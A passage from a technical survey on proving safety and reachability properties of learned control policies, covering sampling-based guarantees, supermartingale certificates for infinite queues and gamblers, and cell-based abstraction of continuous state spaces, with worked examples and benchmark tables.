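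The tests used robots that cross a grid with obstacles and teams that push a box together. In these results, RNN-ProVe drew up to a million hidden states per task:

| Task | Violations without the classifier | Violations with RNN-ProVe | Stated error (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0% |
| 8 × 8 grid | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05% |
| 16 × 16 grid | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61% |
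| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | not tested | 1.18% | 1.76% |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | not tested | 1.73% | 2.12% |

On the 4 × 4 grid, a method with exact knowledge of the possible hidden states found 1.44%, so the classifier removes most of the false alarms. That method took 223 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for RNN-ProVe. A version of it that used the learned classifier timed out after 45 minutes on the 16 × 16 grid. In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero.

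These percentages count every accepted hidden state equally, however often the policy produces it, so they are not the chance that a run fails. The stated error also depends on the classifier being as accurate on random hidden states as on its validation data. On the 16 × 16 grid, its error rate was 1.64%. At that rate, it would misclassify 16,400 of a million random hidden states, and it accepted only 127,015 of the million. Marzari and Marchesini also limit the method to discrete states and observations, and warn that very rare violations need very large samples.

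### Sound formulas on the wrong runs

Suppose a team trains 20 policies, tests each with 299 runs and keeps one that never failed. If all 20 fail 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, so the team can't claim with 95% confidence that the winner fails less than 1% of the time. The team can test the winner again with 299 fresh runs, or require 597 runs without failure from every candidate. Gros and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing networks by their training return and testing them on new runs. Delgrange and colleagues report the distilled policy with the best trade-off between return and losses for each task. The stated confidence for that policy holds only if the samples used to compute the bounds weren't also used to choose it.

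The confidence level accounts only for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. When Gros and colleagues raised the chance of a failed action from 20% to 50%, as on a more slippery road, their policy matched the best achievable probability of reaching the goal only from positions near the goal line. More runs at 20% would not have revealed this shortfall.

Parallel simulation can break the independence of the runs without anyone noticing. If a hundred machines start from the same random seed, they all produce the same runs, so a set of 18,445 runs contains only about 185 different ones. That many runs only support an error bound of 0.1, ten times the reported bound.

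## Countably infinite state spaces: proof by a function that falls on average

A single proof that covers every length of an unlimited queue usually relies on a supermartingale certificate, a function that gives each state a non-negative number whose expected value falls, or at least does not rise, at each step. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) describes such certificates as locally checkable proof rules. They are locally checkable because a checker only compares each state's number with its expected value one step later, without following a whole run.

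### A queue with a learned admission policy

At each step, either a customer leaves (probability 0.5) or a new one arrives (probability 0.5), and the policy decides whether to admit the new arrival. The trained policy admits arrivals with probability 0.6 at every length. From any length n above zero, the induced Markov chain therefore moves

- to n + 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3,
- to n − 1 with probability 0.5,
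- nowhere with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Nobody can leave an empty queue, so from length 0 the chain moves to 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise stays at 0.

Test runs cannot establish how the network behaves at every queue length, because there are infinitely many lengths. One solution is to cap the input, so that the network receives 100 whenever the queue is longer than 100. Running it on the 101 inputs from 0 to 100 then shows how it behaves at every length. A real network would probably not output exactly 0.6 each time, but the two proofs that follow still work if its admission probability never exceeds 0.6.

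### Proving that the queue empties

Let W(n) = n. For any n above zero,

E[W(next) | n] = 0.3(n + 1) + 0.5(n − 1) + 0.2n = n − 0.2

Suppose the queue starts with 10 customers. Until it empties, its length falls by 0.2 per step on average. The length can't drop below 0, so the expected total fall is at most 10, and the expected number of steps before the queue empties is at most 10 / 0.2 = 50. If the queue had a positive probability of never emptying, this expectation would be infinite, so the queue empties almost surely. Here the expected time is exactly 50, because the average fall is exactly 0.2 per step and the length ends at 0.

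The general theorem replaces the empty queue with any target set T. Suppose W is never negative and, for some fixed ε > 0,

E[W(s′) | s] ≤ W(s) − ε for every state s outside T.

Then a run from s₀ reaches T with probability 1, and its expected hitting time is at most W(s₀)/ε. A function like this is called a ranking supermartingale.

The average fall at each step has to be at least some fixed ε > 0. For example, a queue that grows by one customer at every step never empties, yet W(n) = 1/(n + 1), where n is the queue length, is positive and falls at every step. The falls get smaller, so they can continue forever without W reaching zero.

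### Bounding how long the queue gets

Suppose the staff must open a second counter when 30 customers are waiting. We want to bound the probability that the queue grows from 10 to 30 before it empties.

This needs a function that grows quickly with the length, so that even a small chance of a long queue contributes a lot to its expected value. Try M(n) = zⁿ. Its expected value stays constant if

0.3z + 0.5/z + 0.2 = 1.

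The solutions are z = 1, which gives a constant function and no information, and z = 5/3. Now stop each run when the queue reaches 0 or 30, and let p be the probability that it stops at 30. M starts at (5/3)¹⁰ and keeps this expected value. The runs that stop at 30 contribute p · (5/3)³⁰ to it, and the others can't contribute a negative amount, so

p · (5/3)³⁰ ≤ (5/3)¹⁰

p ≤ (3/5)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000366

The runs that stop at 0 end with M = 1. Including them gives the exact probability, ((5/3)¹⁰ − 1) / ((5/3)³⁰ − 1), or about 0.0000363, so the bound is less than 1% too high.

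Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, state the theorem behind this bound for any region I. If M is never negative and

E[M(s′) | s] ≤ M(s) for every state s in I,

M(s) ≥ 1 for every state s outside I,

then a run from s₀ leaves I with probability at most M(s₀). They call I a stochastic invariant. Unlike an ordinary invariant, runs may leave it, but only with a bounded probability. For the queue, I contains the lengths 0 to 29, M(n) is (5/3)ⁿ⁻³⁰, and the run ends when the queue empties.

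This bound does not cover what happens after the queue empties. The queue has another small chance of growing to 30 each time customers arrive when it is empty, so over an infinite run it reaches 30 with probability 1. A bound over a limited number of steps can still be useful. At length 0, the expected value of (5/3)ⁿ rises from 1 to 1.2 in one step, so 10,000 steps can add at most 2,000 to it. The probability of reaching 30 within 10,000 steps is at most ((5/3)¹⁰ + 2,000) / (5/3)³⁰, or about 0.0005.

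### Certificates for any LTL requirement

Suppose the requirement is that the queue empties again and again, GF empty. As a Streett pair, this is (A, B) with every length in A and only length 0 in B. In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) introduced a certificate for any such pair, the Streett supermartingale. It consists of a set of states I and a non-negative function W on I, with constants ε > 0 and K > 0, such that:

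1. I is an invariant, so it contains the start and the chain never leaves it.
2. In every state of I that is in A but not in B, E[W(s′) | s] ≤ W(s) − ε.
3. In every state of I that is in neither A nor B, E[W(s′) | s] ≤ W(s).
4. In every state of I that is in B, E[W(s′) | s] ≤ W(s) + K.

If such a certificate exists, the chain satisfies the Streett pair almost surely. For the queue, the set I can contain every length, and W(n) = n works with ε = 0.2 and K = 0.3. The queue needs no new function because the certificate allows the average rise of 0.3 at length 0.

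The certificate works because W bounds the expected number of visits to A before the run next visits B. When a run starts from a state s in I outside B, W never rises on average before the run reaches B, falls on average by at least ε at each visit to A, and can't go below zero. The expected number of visits to A is therefore at most W(s)/ε, by the same argument that gave the queue's bound of 50 steps. A run that violated the requirement would visit A infinitely often after its last visit to B, which has probability 0 because the expected number of visits is finite.

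This argument does not use condition 4, and the 2026 definition by Abate and colleagues omits it. The 2024 paper has a different proof, which requires condition 4 and is based on a convergence theorem by Robbins and Siegmund. The theorem shows that if a non-negative quantity rises and falls over time, then with probability 1 either its expected falls have a finite sum or its permitted rises have an infinite sum. If each visit to A outside B counts as a fall of ε and each visit to B as a rise of K, this is the Streett condition.

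A Streett supermartingale can prove that an "or" holds almost surely even when neither half does. In an example from the 2024 paper, a process starts at 0 and, with probability 0.5 each, counts through either the positive numbers 1, 2, 3, … or the odd negative numbers −1, −3, −5, …. The number must be even infinitely often or eventually stay negative. Each half holds with probability 0.5, so neither can be proved to hold almost surely on its own. The Streett pair has the non-negative numbers in A and the even numbers in B. The function that is 1 on odd numbers and 0 on even ones satisfies all the conditions because it falls at odd positive numbers, rises only at even numbers, and stays constant on the odd negative ones.

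The same process shows why the certificate needs an invariant. Suppose the process starts at a positive number and is only required to be even infinitely often, so that A contains every integer. Without an invariant, W would have to fall forever along the odd negative numbers, which is impossible for a non-negative function. Choosing the positive numbers as I excludes these unreachable states.

For other LTL formulas, the certificate is a function on the product of the chain and the formula's automaton, and each Streett pair needs its own W. For the formula F empty (the queue eventually empties), the automaton has the states "waiting" and "reached", with A = {waiting} and B = ∅. W can be n + 1 in "waiting" and 0 in "reached". The extra 1 is needed because the automaton lags one step behind the chain, so W has to fall once more after the queue empties.

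### Requirements with a probability below 1

With the drift reversed, the queue grows with probability 0.5 and shrinks with probability 0.3. It may empty early on, but if it gets long it will probably keep growing. The probability that a queue of length 10 ever empties is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.00605.

The function M(n) = 0.6ⁿ proves that the probability is no higher. Its expected value stays the same at each step, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 / 0.6 + 0.2 = 1, and it equals 1 when the queue is empty. With the lengths above 0 as the region I, the theorem on stochastic invariants gives an upper bound of M(10) = 0.6¹⁰.

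A lower bound needs two functions. Let I contain the lengths 0 to 19, and end the run when the queue empties. The function

M(n) = (1 − 0.6ⁿ) / (1 − 0.6²⁰), with M(n) = 1 from length 20 on,

keeps its expected value inside I, so it bounds the probability of leaving. The function W(n) = 20 − n falls by 0.2 on average at lengths 1 to 19, so a run that stays in I empties almost surely. Together they prove that the queue empties with probability at least 1 − M(10), or about 0.00601. If I stopped at length 11, the bound would be 0.0039. A larger region gives a better bound, but I can't include every length, because W would then have to fall forever on runs where the queue keeps growing.

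Abate, Giacobbe and Roy's 2025 theorem generalises this to every omega-regular property. It combines a function M for the region I with a Streett supermartingale for each Streett pair. The conditions on the Streett supermartingales need to hold only inside I. The property then holds with probability at least 1 − M(s₀). Applying the theorem to the negated formula gives an upper bound on this probability.

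Abate and colleagues give the example of a gambler who wins 1 dollar with probability 0.51 and otherwise loses 1 dollar. The requirement is that the gambler's wealth eventually stays at 100 dollars or more and never drops below 10 before then. They prove that a gambler who starts with 50 dollars meets this requirement with probability between 0.80 and 0.83. Enlarging the region in the proof of the upper bound from 100 to 200 dollars lowers that bound to 0.81.

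*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton instead. It accepts a run that visits certain automaton states infinitely often, so the proof has to handle only one recurrence condition. But the automaton can have several possible transitions in the early part of a run, and whoever constructs the proof has to choose between them. Any choice gives a valid lower bound, but a bad choice can make the bound useless. For FG e, if the choice always postpones the transition after which e must hold forever, the lower bound is 0, however likely FG e is.

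### When cutting the queue off works

A simpler approach is to ignore all lengths from some limit N onwards and solve the remaining finite chain. The probability of emptying before the queue reaches N is a lower bound on the probability of ever emptying. Adding the probability of reaching N first gives an upper bound, since those runs might still empty later. These are the bounds for a queue that starts with 10 customers:

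| Limit N | Original queue: lower bound | Original queue: upper bound | Reversed queue: lower bound | Reversed queue: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.993990 | 1 | 0.006010 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.999964 | 1 | 0.006046 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.999999999 | 1 | 0.006047 | 1 |
| True value | 1 | 1 | 0.006047 | 0.006047 |

For the original queue, the error is at most the probability of reaching the limit, which shrinks quickly as the limit grows. For the reversed queue, the lower bound approaches the true value but the upper bound stays at 1. This is because the queue either empties or reaches the limit in every run, and the truncated model has no information about how rarely runs return from beyond the limit. The function 0.6ⁿ provides this information because it covers all queue lengths.

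Cutting off works for decisive chains. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) defines a chain as decisive for a target if, with probability 1, a run reaches either the target or a state from which the target is unreachable. The reversed queue is not decisive, because an empty queue is always reachable but most runs never reach it.

For decisive chains, *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models* (2023) gives an algorithm that, like partial exploration, narrows the gap between a lower and an upper bound as it explores more of the chain. It always stops with a gap as small as the user asks for, but it needs a way to decide whether the target is reachable from a given state, which can be difficult in an infinite model.

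*Decisive Markov Chains* (2007) gives two conditions that each guarantee decisiveness. One is a finite attractor, which is a finite set of states that a run visits with probability 1. The other is global coarseness, which means that the probability of reaching the target from any state is either 0 or at least some fixed positive number. The reversed queue fails the coarseness condition because the probability of emptying from length n is 0.6ⁿ, which is always positive but approaches 0 as n grows.

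A ranking supermartingale can prove that a finite attractor exists, and so justify cutting off the state space. Suppose the trained policy admits everyone while at most 20 customers are waiting, and admits each arrival with probability 0.6 when the queue is longer. W(n) = n then falls on average only above length 20, which is enough to show that the queue always returns to a length between 0 and 20. We can therefore cut the queue off and use a model checker on the short lengths. If the queue starts with 10 customers and we cut it off at 50, the error is about 0.0000015.

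The result also depends on how the model treats the cut. Many modellers give the queue a maximum length and turn away customers who arrive when it is full. With a maximum length of 50, the reversed queue is a finite chain in which every state can reach the empty queue, so a model checker will correctly report that it empties with probability 1. In the unlimited queue, the probability is 0.006. If the real waiting room holds 50 people, the answer of 1 is right but not much use, since the queue takes about 1.5 trillion steps on average to empty.

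When the property has a deadline, cutting off the state space at a large enough queue length gives an exact answer, even for the reversed queue. A queue that starts with 10 customers can't have more than 110 after 100 steps, so longer lengths don't affect what happens within those steps.

Some infinite chains also have a regular structure that makes cutting unnecessary. Let x be the probability that the reversed queue ever gets one customer shorter than it is now. It can shrink immediately, stay the same and try again, or grow and then have to shrink twice, so

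x = 0.3 + 0.2x + 0.5x².

The solutions are 0.6 and 1, and the smaller one is the probability. Emptying from length 10 requires ten such reductions, so its probability is 0.6¹⁰. *Beyond Decisiveness* describes a similar approach for probabilistic pushdown automata, which are finite programs with an unlimited stack. The approach expresses the reachability probability as a formula over the real numbers, which a solver can evaluate to any precision.

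### True requirements without a Streett supermartingale

If the policy admits every arrival, the original queue is a symmetric random walk, growing or shrinking with probability 0.5 each. The expected value of M(n) = n then stays constant, so a queue of length 10 reaches a limit N before emptying with probability 10/N. This probability approaches 0 as N grows, so the queue empties almost surely.

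However, the queue's expected time to empty is infinite. Let h be the expected time to get from length 1 to length 0. Getting from 2 to 0 takes 2h, because the queue has to shrink by one twice. From length 1, the queue takes one step and then is either empty or has length 2, so h = 1 + 0.5 × 2h = 1 + h. No finite number satisfies this equation. A ranking supermartingale would prove a finite expected time, so none exists. Capping the queue length still works, but for an error of at most 0.001 from length 10, the limit has to be 10,000, compared with 24 for the policy that admits 60% of arrivals.

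*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification* (Kura and Unno, 2025) shows that a function satisfying conditions 2 and 3 on an invariant exists if and only if the expected number of visits to A before the next visit to B is finite from every state of that invariant. If this number is infinite from even one state, no such certificate exists on that invariant.

With the limit K on rises in B, the certificate proves even less. Suppose a server takes a batch of customers, serves one per step, and then takes a batch one customer larger. Let A be the states where it is serving and B the states between batches. The server always finishes its batch, so it visits B infinitely often. Without condition 4, W can be 0 between batches and, during a batch, the number of customers left plus 1. But each new batch makes W rise further than the last, so no fixed K is large enough. Kura and Unno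 use a program with this behaviour to show that the original 2024 certificate can't prove some requirements that hold even without randomness.

They also propose certificates that work when the expected number of visits is infinite. A lexicographic certificate uses several numbers in order of priority, and when one of them falls, the later ones may rise. For example, a queue may receive a burst of 2, 4, 8, ... customers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., after which the server removes one per step. Each burst size adds at least 0.5 to the expected number of steps until one customer is left, so the total is infinite. The certificate's first number can fall from 1 to 0 when the burst arrives, which allows its second, the number of waiting customers, to jump at that step.

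Lexicographic certificates still can't prove every requirement that holds almost surely. Kura and Unno describe another kind that can, in which the function assigns each state a probability distribution over the number of remaining visits to A. But they know of no algorithm for finding them.

### Complete rules for countable state spaces

In May 2026, Abate, Ichtchenko, Giacobbe and Roy published the first complete rules for omega-regular properties on countable state spaces to use only functions whose values are ordinary numbers. Their main example extends that of the gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets on a fair coin. A casino lends the gambler money, but the coin favours the casino while the gambler is in debt. The requirement is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

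Suppose a gambler in debt wins each toss with probability 0.375. From a debt of 1 dollar, the gambler eventually becomes solvent with probability 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6, and from a larger debt the probability is lower. The gambler therefore returns to solvency k times with probability at most 0.6ᵏ, so almost surely returns only finitely often. Each solvent period also ends almost surely, so the requirement holds with probability 1. But a solvent period has infinite expected length, so no Streett supermartingale exists.

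The new rule handles these two parts of the argument separately. It needs a region I and, for each Streett pair, a region J inside I and outside A, such that:

- from every state in J, the run later visits A with probability at most some fixed number below 1,
- from every state in I, the run almost surely goes on to reach B, reach J or leave I.

The probability that the requirement holds is then at least the probability that the run stays in I forever. In the casino, I contains every amount of wealth and J contains every debt. The rule works because each time a run visits J, it has at least some fixed probability of never visiting A again. With probability 1, a run that visits J infinitely often therefore visits A only finitely often.

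Functions on states can prove each part. We can bound the probability of visiting A from J with an M as before, here 0.6 raised to the size of the debt. To prove that the run reaches its target, the paper uses existing rules for the termination of probabilistic programs. One rule requires a non-negative function W that is zero exactly on the target. Outside the target, W must never rise on average, and from any state where it has value r, it must fall by at least d(r) with probability at least p(r). Both d(r) and p(r) must be positive and must not increase as r grows.

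The symmetric queue satisfies this with W(n) = n, a fall of 1 and a probability of 0.5. Starting from length 10, the queue has probability 0.001 of reaching length 10,000 before it empties. While it is shorter than 10,000, it has at least a fixed positive chance of emptying within the next 10,000 steps, so the probability that it stays between 0 and 10,000 forever is 0. It therefore empties with probability at least 0.999. Raising the limit of 10,000 brings this bound as close to 1 as we like, so the queue empties with probability 1.

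The condition on the size of the fall also prevents a false proof for the reversed queue. For that queue, W(n) = 1 − 0.6ⁿ never rises on average and is zero only when the queue is empty. But W stays below 1, and its possible falls shrink towards zero as the queue grows. Every fall would have to be at least d(1), which must be positive, so no suitable d exists.

Abate and Ichtchenko prove that if a countable chain satisfies the requirement almost surely, there are regions and functions that fit the rule. If the chain satisfies it with a probability p below 1, then for any positive margin, some certificate proves a probability of at least p minus that margin. Splitting the proof into regions also works for uncountable state spaces, but no complete rule for reaching a target is available there yet.

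### Finding a certificate

Completeness guarantees that a certificate exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. The proof relies on sets that would make the certificate largely unnecessary if they could be computed. It defines J as the states outside A from which the run returns to A with probability at most 0.5. For requirements with a probability below 1, it defines I as the states from which the requirement is met with at least a certain probability.

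No algorithm can find a certificate for every requirement that holds. A Markov chain on a countable state space can represent any computer program, and "the program never stops" is an LTL requirement. If an algorithm could find a certificate for every requirement that holds, we could run it alongside the program. Either the program would stop or the algorithm would find a certificate that it never does. We could then decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

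In practice, a program searches among functions of a fixed form, called a template. One template for the original queue is W(n) = an + b. This function falls by 0.2a on average, so a fall of at least 1 requires a ≥ 5, and W(n) = 5n is a solution. Abate and colleagues showed in 2024 that the search is a linear program, which standard solvers handle well, if the policy is fixed, the user provides the invariant, and the functions and expected values are piecewise linear. Searching for the invariant at the same time is harder because the constraints then contain products of unknown numbers.

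A template can be too simple to give a useful bound. For the probability that the original queue grows from 10 to 30 before emptying, the linear function n/30 satisfies the conditions but proves only a bound of 0.33. The quadratic function (n² + 2n)/960 gives 0.125, while the exponential function gave 0.0000366. A weak bound may therefore be due to the template rather than the policy. In their 2025 experiments, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy got tighter bounds for a gambler as they raised the polynomial degree from 2 to 5, but they warn that solving for polynomials takes a lot of computation.

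*Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the function is never negative, and reports that template searches succeed substantially more often as a result. Other methods replace the template with a neural network or derive the certificate from the policy's value function. Either way, the conditions must still hold in every state the run can reach, so a failed search isn't evidence against the policy.

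## Continuous state spaces: divide the space into cells

A certificate covers infinitely many states with one function. In a continuous state space, there is also a way to get back to a finite model: divide the space into cells and compute bounds that hold for every state in a cell. As in predicate abstraction, the answers of the smaller model bound those of the original. For a policy and a hazard, the procedure is:

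1. Cut the state space into cells. Treat a cell that contains any hazard state as hazardous.
2. For each cell, bound the policy's output over all states in the cell.
3. For each pair of cells, find the lowest and highest probability of moving from a state in one to the other.
4. Solve the resulting model for the worst and the best case.

With a fixed policy, this gives an interval Markov chain, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single probability. If some choices remain open, it gives an interval MDP.

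### A robot that follows a line

Let x be a robot's distance in metres to the right of a painted line. At each step, the trained policy moves the robot by u = −0.5x, and the uneven floor adds a random w, uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The position therefore changes by the rule

x′ = x + u + w = 0.5x + w

The robot starts between 0.4 and 0.5 and has to be within 0.2 of the line after two steps. The cells are 0.1 wide. From x = 0.4, the next position lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the robot has no chance of landing in the cell [0.3, 0.4]. From x = 0.5, it lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and a quarter of that range is in [0.3, 0.4]. The probability of moving from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.3, 0.4] is therefore between 0 and 0.25. From the half-cell [0.4, 0.45], the probability is between 0 and 0.125.

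The same calculation gives a probability of exactly 0.5 of moving to [0.2, 0.3], and between 0.25 and 0.5 of getting within 0.2 of the line. A robot within 0.2 of the line stays within 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. After one more step, a robot in [0.2, 0.3] is still more than 0.2 away with probability at most 0.25, and one in [0.3, 0.4] with probability at most 0.5.

For the worst case, the solver gives the most dangerous cell as much probability as its range allows, then the next most dangerous, until the total is 1. Here it assigns 0.25 to [0.3, 0.4], 0.5 to [0.2, 0.3] and the remaining 0.25 to the safe positions. The failure probability is then at most 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. For the best case, the solver starts with the safest cells instead, which gives a failure probability of 0. Robust value iteration repeats this calculation for every cell and every step.

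The bounds are loose because the worst case treats every robot that lands in [0.2, 0.3] as if it were at 0.3. Smaller cells reduce this error:

| Cell width | Cells from 0.2 to 0.5 | Best-case failure probability | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 0.0313 | 0.1875 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 0.0563 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 0.0619 | 0.1416 |
| Exact values | | 0.0625 (from x = 0.4) | 0.1406 (from x = 0.5) |

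Three cells can't prove that the policy meets a failure limit of 20%, but six can.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 cells per dimension, two dimensions need 10⁴ cells and six need 10¹². In six dimensions, storing two 8-byte bounds per cell would take 16 terabytes, and halving the cell width would multiply the number of cells by 64. If noise can spread the next state over 20 cells in each of the six dimensions, every cell has 64 million possible successors.

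Step 2 can introduce a further error. A real network is more complicated than −0.5x, so a program may establish only that u lies between −0.25 and −0.2 for every x in [0.4, 0.5]. If it then adds the extremes of x and u, it gets a range of 0.15 to 0.3 for x + u, although the true range is 0.2 to 0.25. The 0.3 comes from adding the correction for position 0.4 to position 0.5. As a result, the upper bound on the chance of landing in [0.3, 0.4] doubles to 0.5.

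### Policies whose actions can fail

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies policies that pick one action in each state but act through unreliable actuators. In its experiments, every action has a 20% chance of running twice. Everything else is deterministic, so seven steps from one exact starting state allow at most 2⁷ = 128 runs. A program could list these, but it could not do so for every starting state in a region, because there are infinitely many.

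Their method, MOSAIC, works with boxes, which give each state variable a range:

1. Find out which actions the network picks in a box. To do this, add a layer to the network whose output is negative exactly where the network picks a given action, and bound that output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, halve the box along its longest side and try again.
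2. For each piece of the box and each possible fault, compute a new box that contains all the next states.
3. Repeat this for the new boxes until the deadline, but stop at any box that touches a failure state.
4. Use PRISM to compute the maximum failure probability of the resulting MDP.

This MDP has choices even though the policy fixes every action, because knowing which box a run is in doesn't determine its exact state. Each piece of the box becomes a choice, and taking the maximum over these choices covers the worst piece. The result is an upper bound for every starting state in the box. If the bound is too high, the program splits the starting box and analyses the parts separately.

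Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on two balancing tasks, both over seven steps. The pendulum task has two state variables and needed about 160,000 abstract states, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. Balancing a pole on a cart involves four variables but needed only about 75,000 abstract states, because the program builds only boxes that runs might reach. The pendulum took roughly 50 minutes and the pole on a cart roughly 30. For the pendulum, splitting revealed new starting regions where the upper bound on the probability of failure is zero.

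### Policies that choose at random

If a policy samples its actions, their probabilities vary within a cell. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore builds an interval MDP. It also replaces boxes with template polyhedra, shapes with flat faces whose directions the user fixes in advance. Rectangles and octagons are special cases. The choice of directions matters because the boundary between "brake" and "accelerate" is often slanted, and it takes many rectangles to follow it. One region of a cruise-control policy needed 450 rectangles or 334 octagons, but only 25 polyhedra with directions chosen to suit the policy.

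The program bounds the action probabilities by solving mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The networks consist of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. For each neuron, a variable that is either 0 or 1 encodes which case applies. The solver finds the lowest and highest score of each action over the polyhedron. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each action by the sum of e^score over all actions.

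An action is most likely when its own score is highest and the other scores are lowest. If "brake" scores between 1 and 2 and "accelerate" between 0 and 1, the probability of braking is at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5. The paper's formula for the upper bound uses 1 minus the other actions' lowest scores, apparently a misprint. It gives 0.73 in this example, which is below the actual probability of 0.88 in a state with scores 2 and 0, so a reimplementation should use the lowest scores directly.

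If the range of probabilities for any action is wider than a threshold φ, the program splits the polyhedron. Solving the optimisation problems is slow, so the program first samples 1,000 states. If the sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, it can split without solving them. The samples also help it choose a cut that separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

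The benchmarks are a ball that a paddle has to keep bouncing, a car that must not run into the one ahead, and a pendulum. To save time, the program can merge a new polyhedron into an earlier one that contains it. These are some of the results:

| Task | Steps | Shape | φ | Merging | Abstract states | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
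| Ball, large starting region | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, large starting region | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Cruise control | 7 | chosen polyhedra | 0.33 | no | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 |
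| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 16,695 | 0.057 | 69 |

The bounds for cruise control differ by a factor of 20, although the policy is the same in every row. For the ball, one setting allows a failure probability of up to 0.63, and another proves that the policy never fails within 20 steps. The chosen polyhedra reduced the number of pieces but did not improve the bounds, possibly because large polyhedra eventually overlap the unsafe region.

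The horizons are short, typically the longest that the program could handle within three hours. For the pendulum, runs with smaller values of φ or other shapes timed out. Both methods also assume that each step has finitely many outcomes, so neither covers the continuous noise of the line-following robot without an extra calculation to bound the landing probabilities.

### Bounds that keep improving

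A grid fixes the precision in advance. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (Grover, Křetínský and colleagues, 2020) instead gives an algorithm that keeps narrowing a lower and an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a target. Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops it. The algorithm works much like partial exploration, but must extend its results to states it never visits.

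The algorithm does this using a Lipschitz constant C, which limits how fast the probability can change with distance. If the probability at a sampled state t lies between L(t) and U(t), then at any state s it lies between L(t) − C · d(s, t) and U(t) + C · d(s, t), where d is the distance. The algorithm takes the tightest such bounds over all samples. It then picks another state, replaces that state's bounds with the expected bounds one step later, and adds the state to the samples.

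For the line-following robot, a known constant lets a single sample bound the failure probability across a range of starts. From x = 0.45, the robot fails the two-step requirement with probability 0.0977. Between 0.4 and 0.5, this probability changes by less than 1 per metre, so C = 1 is valid and every start in that range fails with probability between 0.0477 and 0.1477. This upper bound is slightly better than the one from 30 cells, but only because the probability at x = 0.45 is known exactly. The algorithm normally starts with bounds of 0 and 1 everywhere and needs many samples.

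No algorithm can approximate these probabilities for every continuous MDP, so some assumptions are unavoidable. Grover and colleagues require the following:

- The user knows C. Otherwise, if the probability rises and falls regularly across the state space, all the samples might land on peaks.
- The program can sample arbitrarily close to every relevant state and approximate expected values as precisely as it needs.
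- Every run almost surely reaches either the target or a known set of states from which the target is unreachable. Without this, the bounds remain valid but the upper one may never converge.

The first assumption can fail for a neural policy that picks a single action, because the failure probability can jump where the network switches from "left" to "right", and then no C is valid. Grover and colleagues allow jumps along known boundaries, such as the edge of a cliff, but for a neural policy the user would first have to locate the boundaries between actions. They present the work mainly as theory, and their prototype has solved only navigation models with one or two dimensions.

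### Following a whole set of states

When the modeller knows limits on a disturbance but not its probabilities, set-based reachability analysis can check whether any permitted disturbance can cause a failure before a deadline. It starts with the set of all starting states, computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them, and uses that to compute a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats these steps until the deadline and checks whether any of the sets of states overlaps the hazard.

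For the line-following robot, the interval [0.4, 0.5] becomes [0.1, 0.35] after one step and [−0.05, 0.275] after two. The upper end approaches 0.2 but never reaches it. This analysis proves that the robot is within 0.21 of the line after five steps, whatever effect the floor has, but it can't prove that the robot gets within 0.2 by any deadline. The interval model could at least show that the probability of failure after two steps is below 0.15.

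Normally distributed noise is unbounded, but a set-based proof can handle it by cutting off the tails. The noise falls more than four standard deviations from its mean with probability of about 0.00006 per step, so a proof that covers all smaller deviations over 50 steps bounds the failure probability at about 0.003.

The computed sets can grow much faster than the true ones. If a program bounds x and u separately, the computed width of the robot's interval changes from d to 1.5d + 0.2 at each step, instead of 0.5d + 0.2. After ten steps, the computed interval is 28.4 metres wide and the true one is 0.4 metres wide. Splitting the starting interval hardly helps. Even from a single starting point, the computed interval would grow to 22.7 metres, because the disturbance adds new width at every step.

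The remedy is to track how the policy's output depends on the state. For example, the tool CROWN-Reach bounds the network from above and below by linear functions of the state and combines these bounds with polynomial approximations of the motion. This would remove the whole error for the line-following policy, because that policy is linear.

### What current tools can prove

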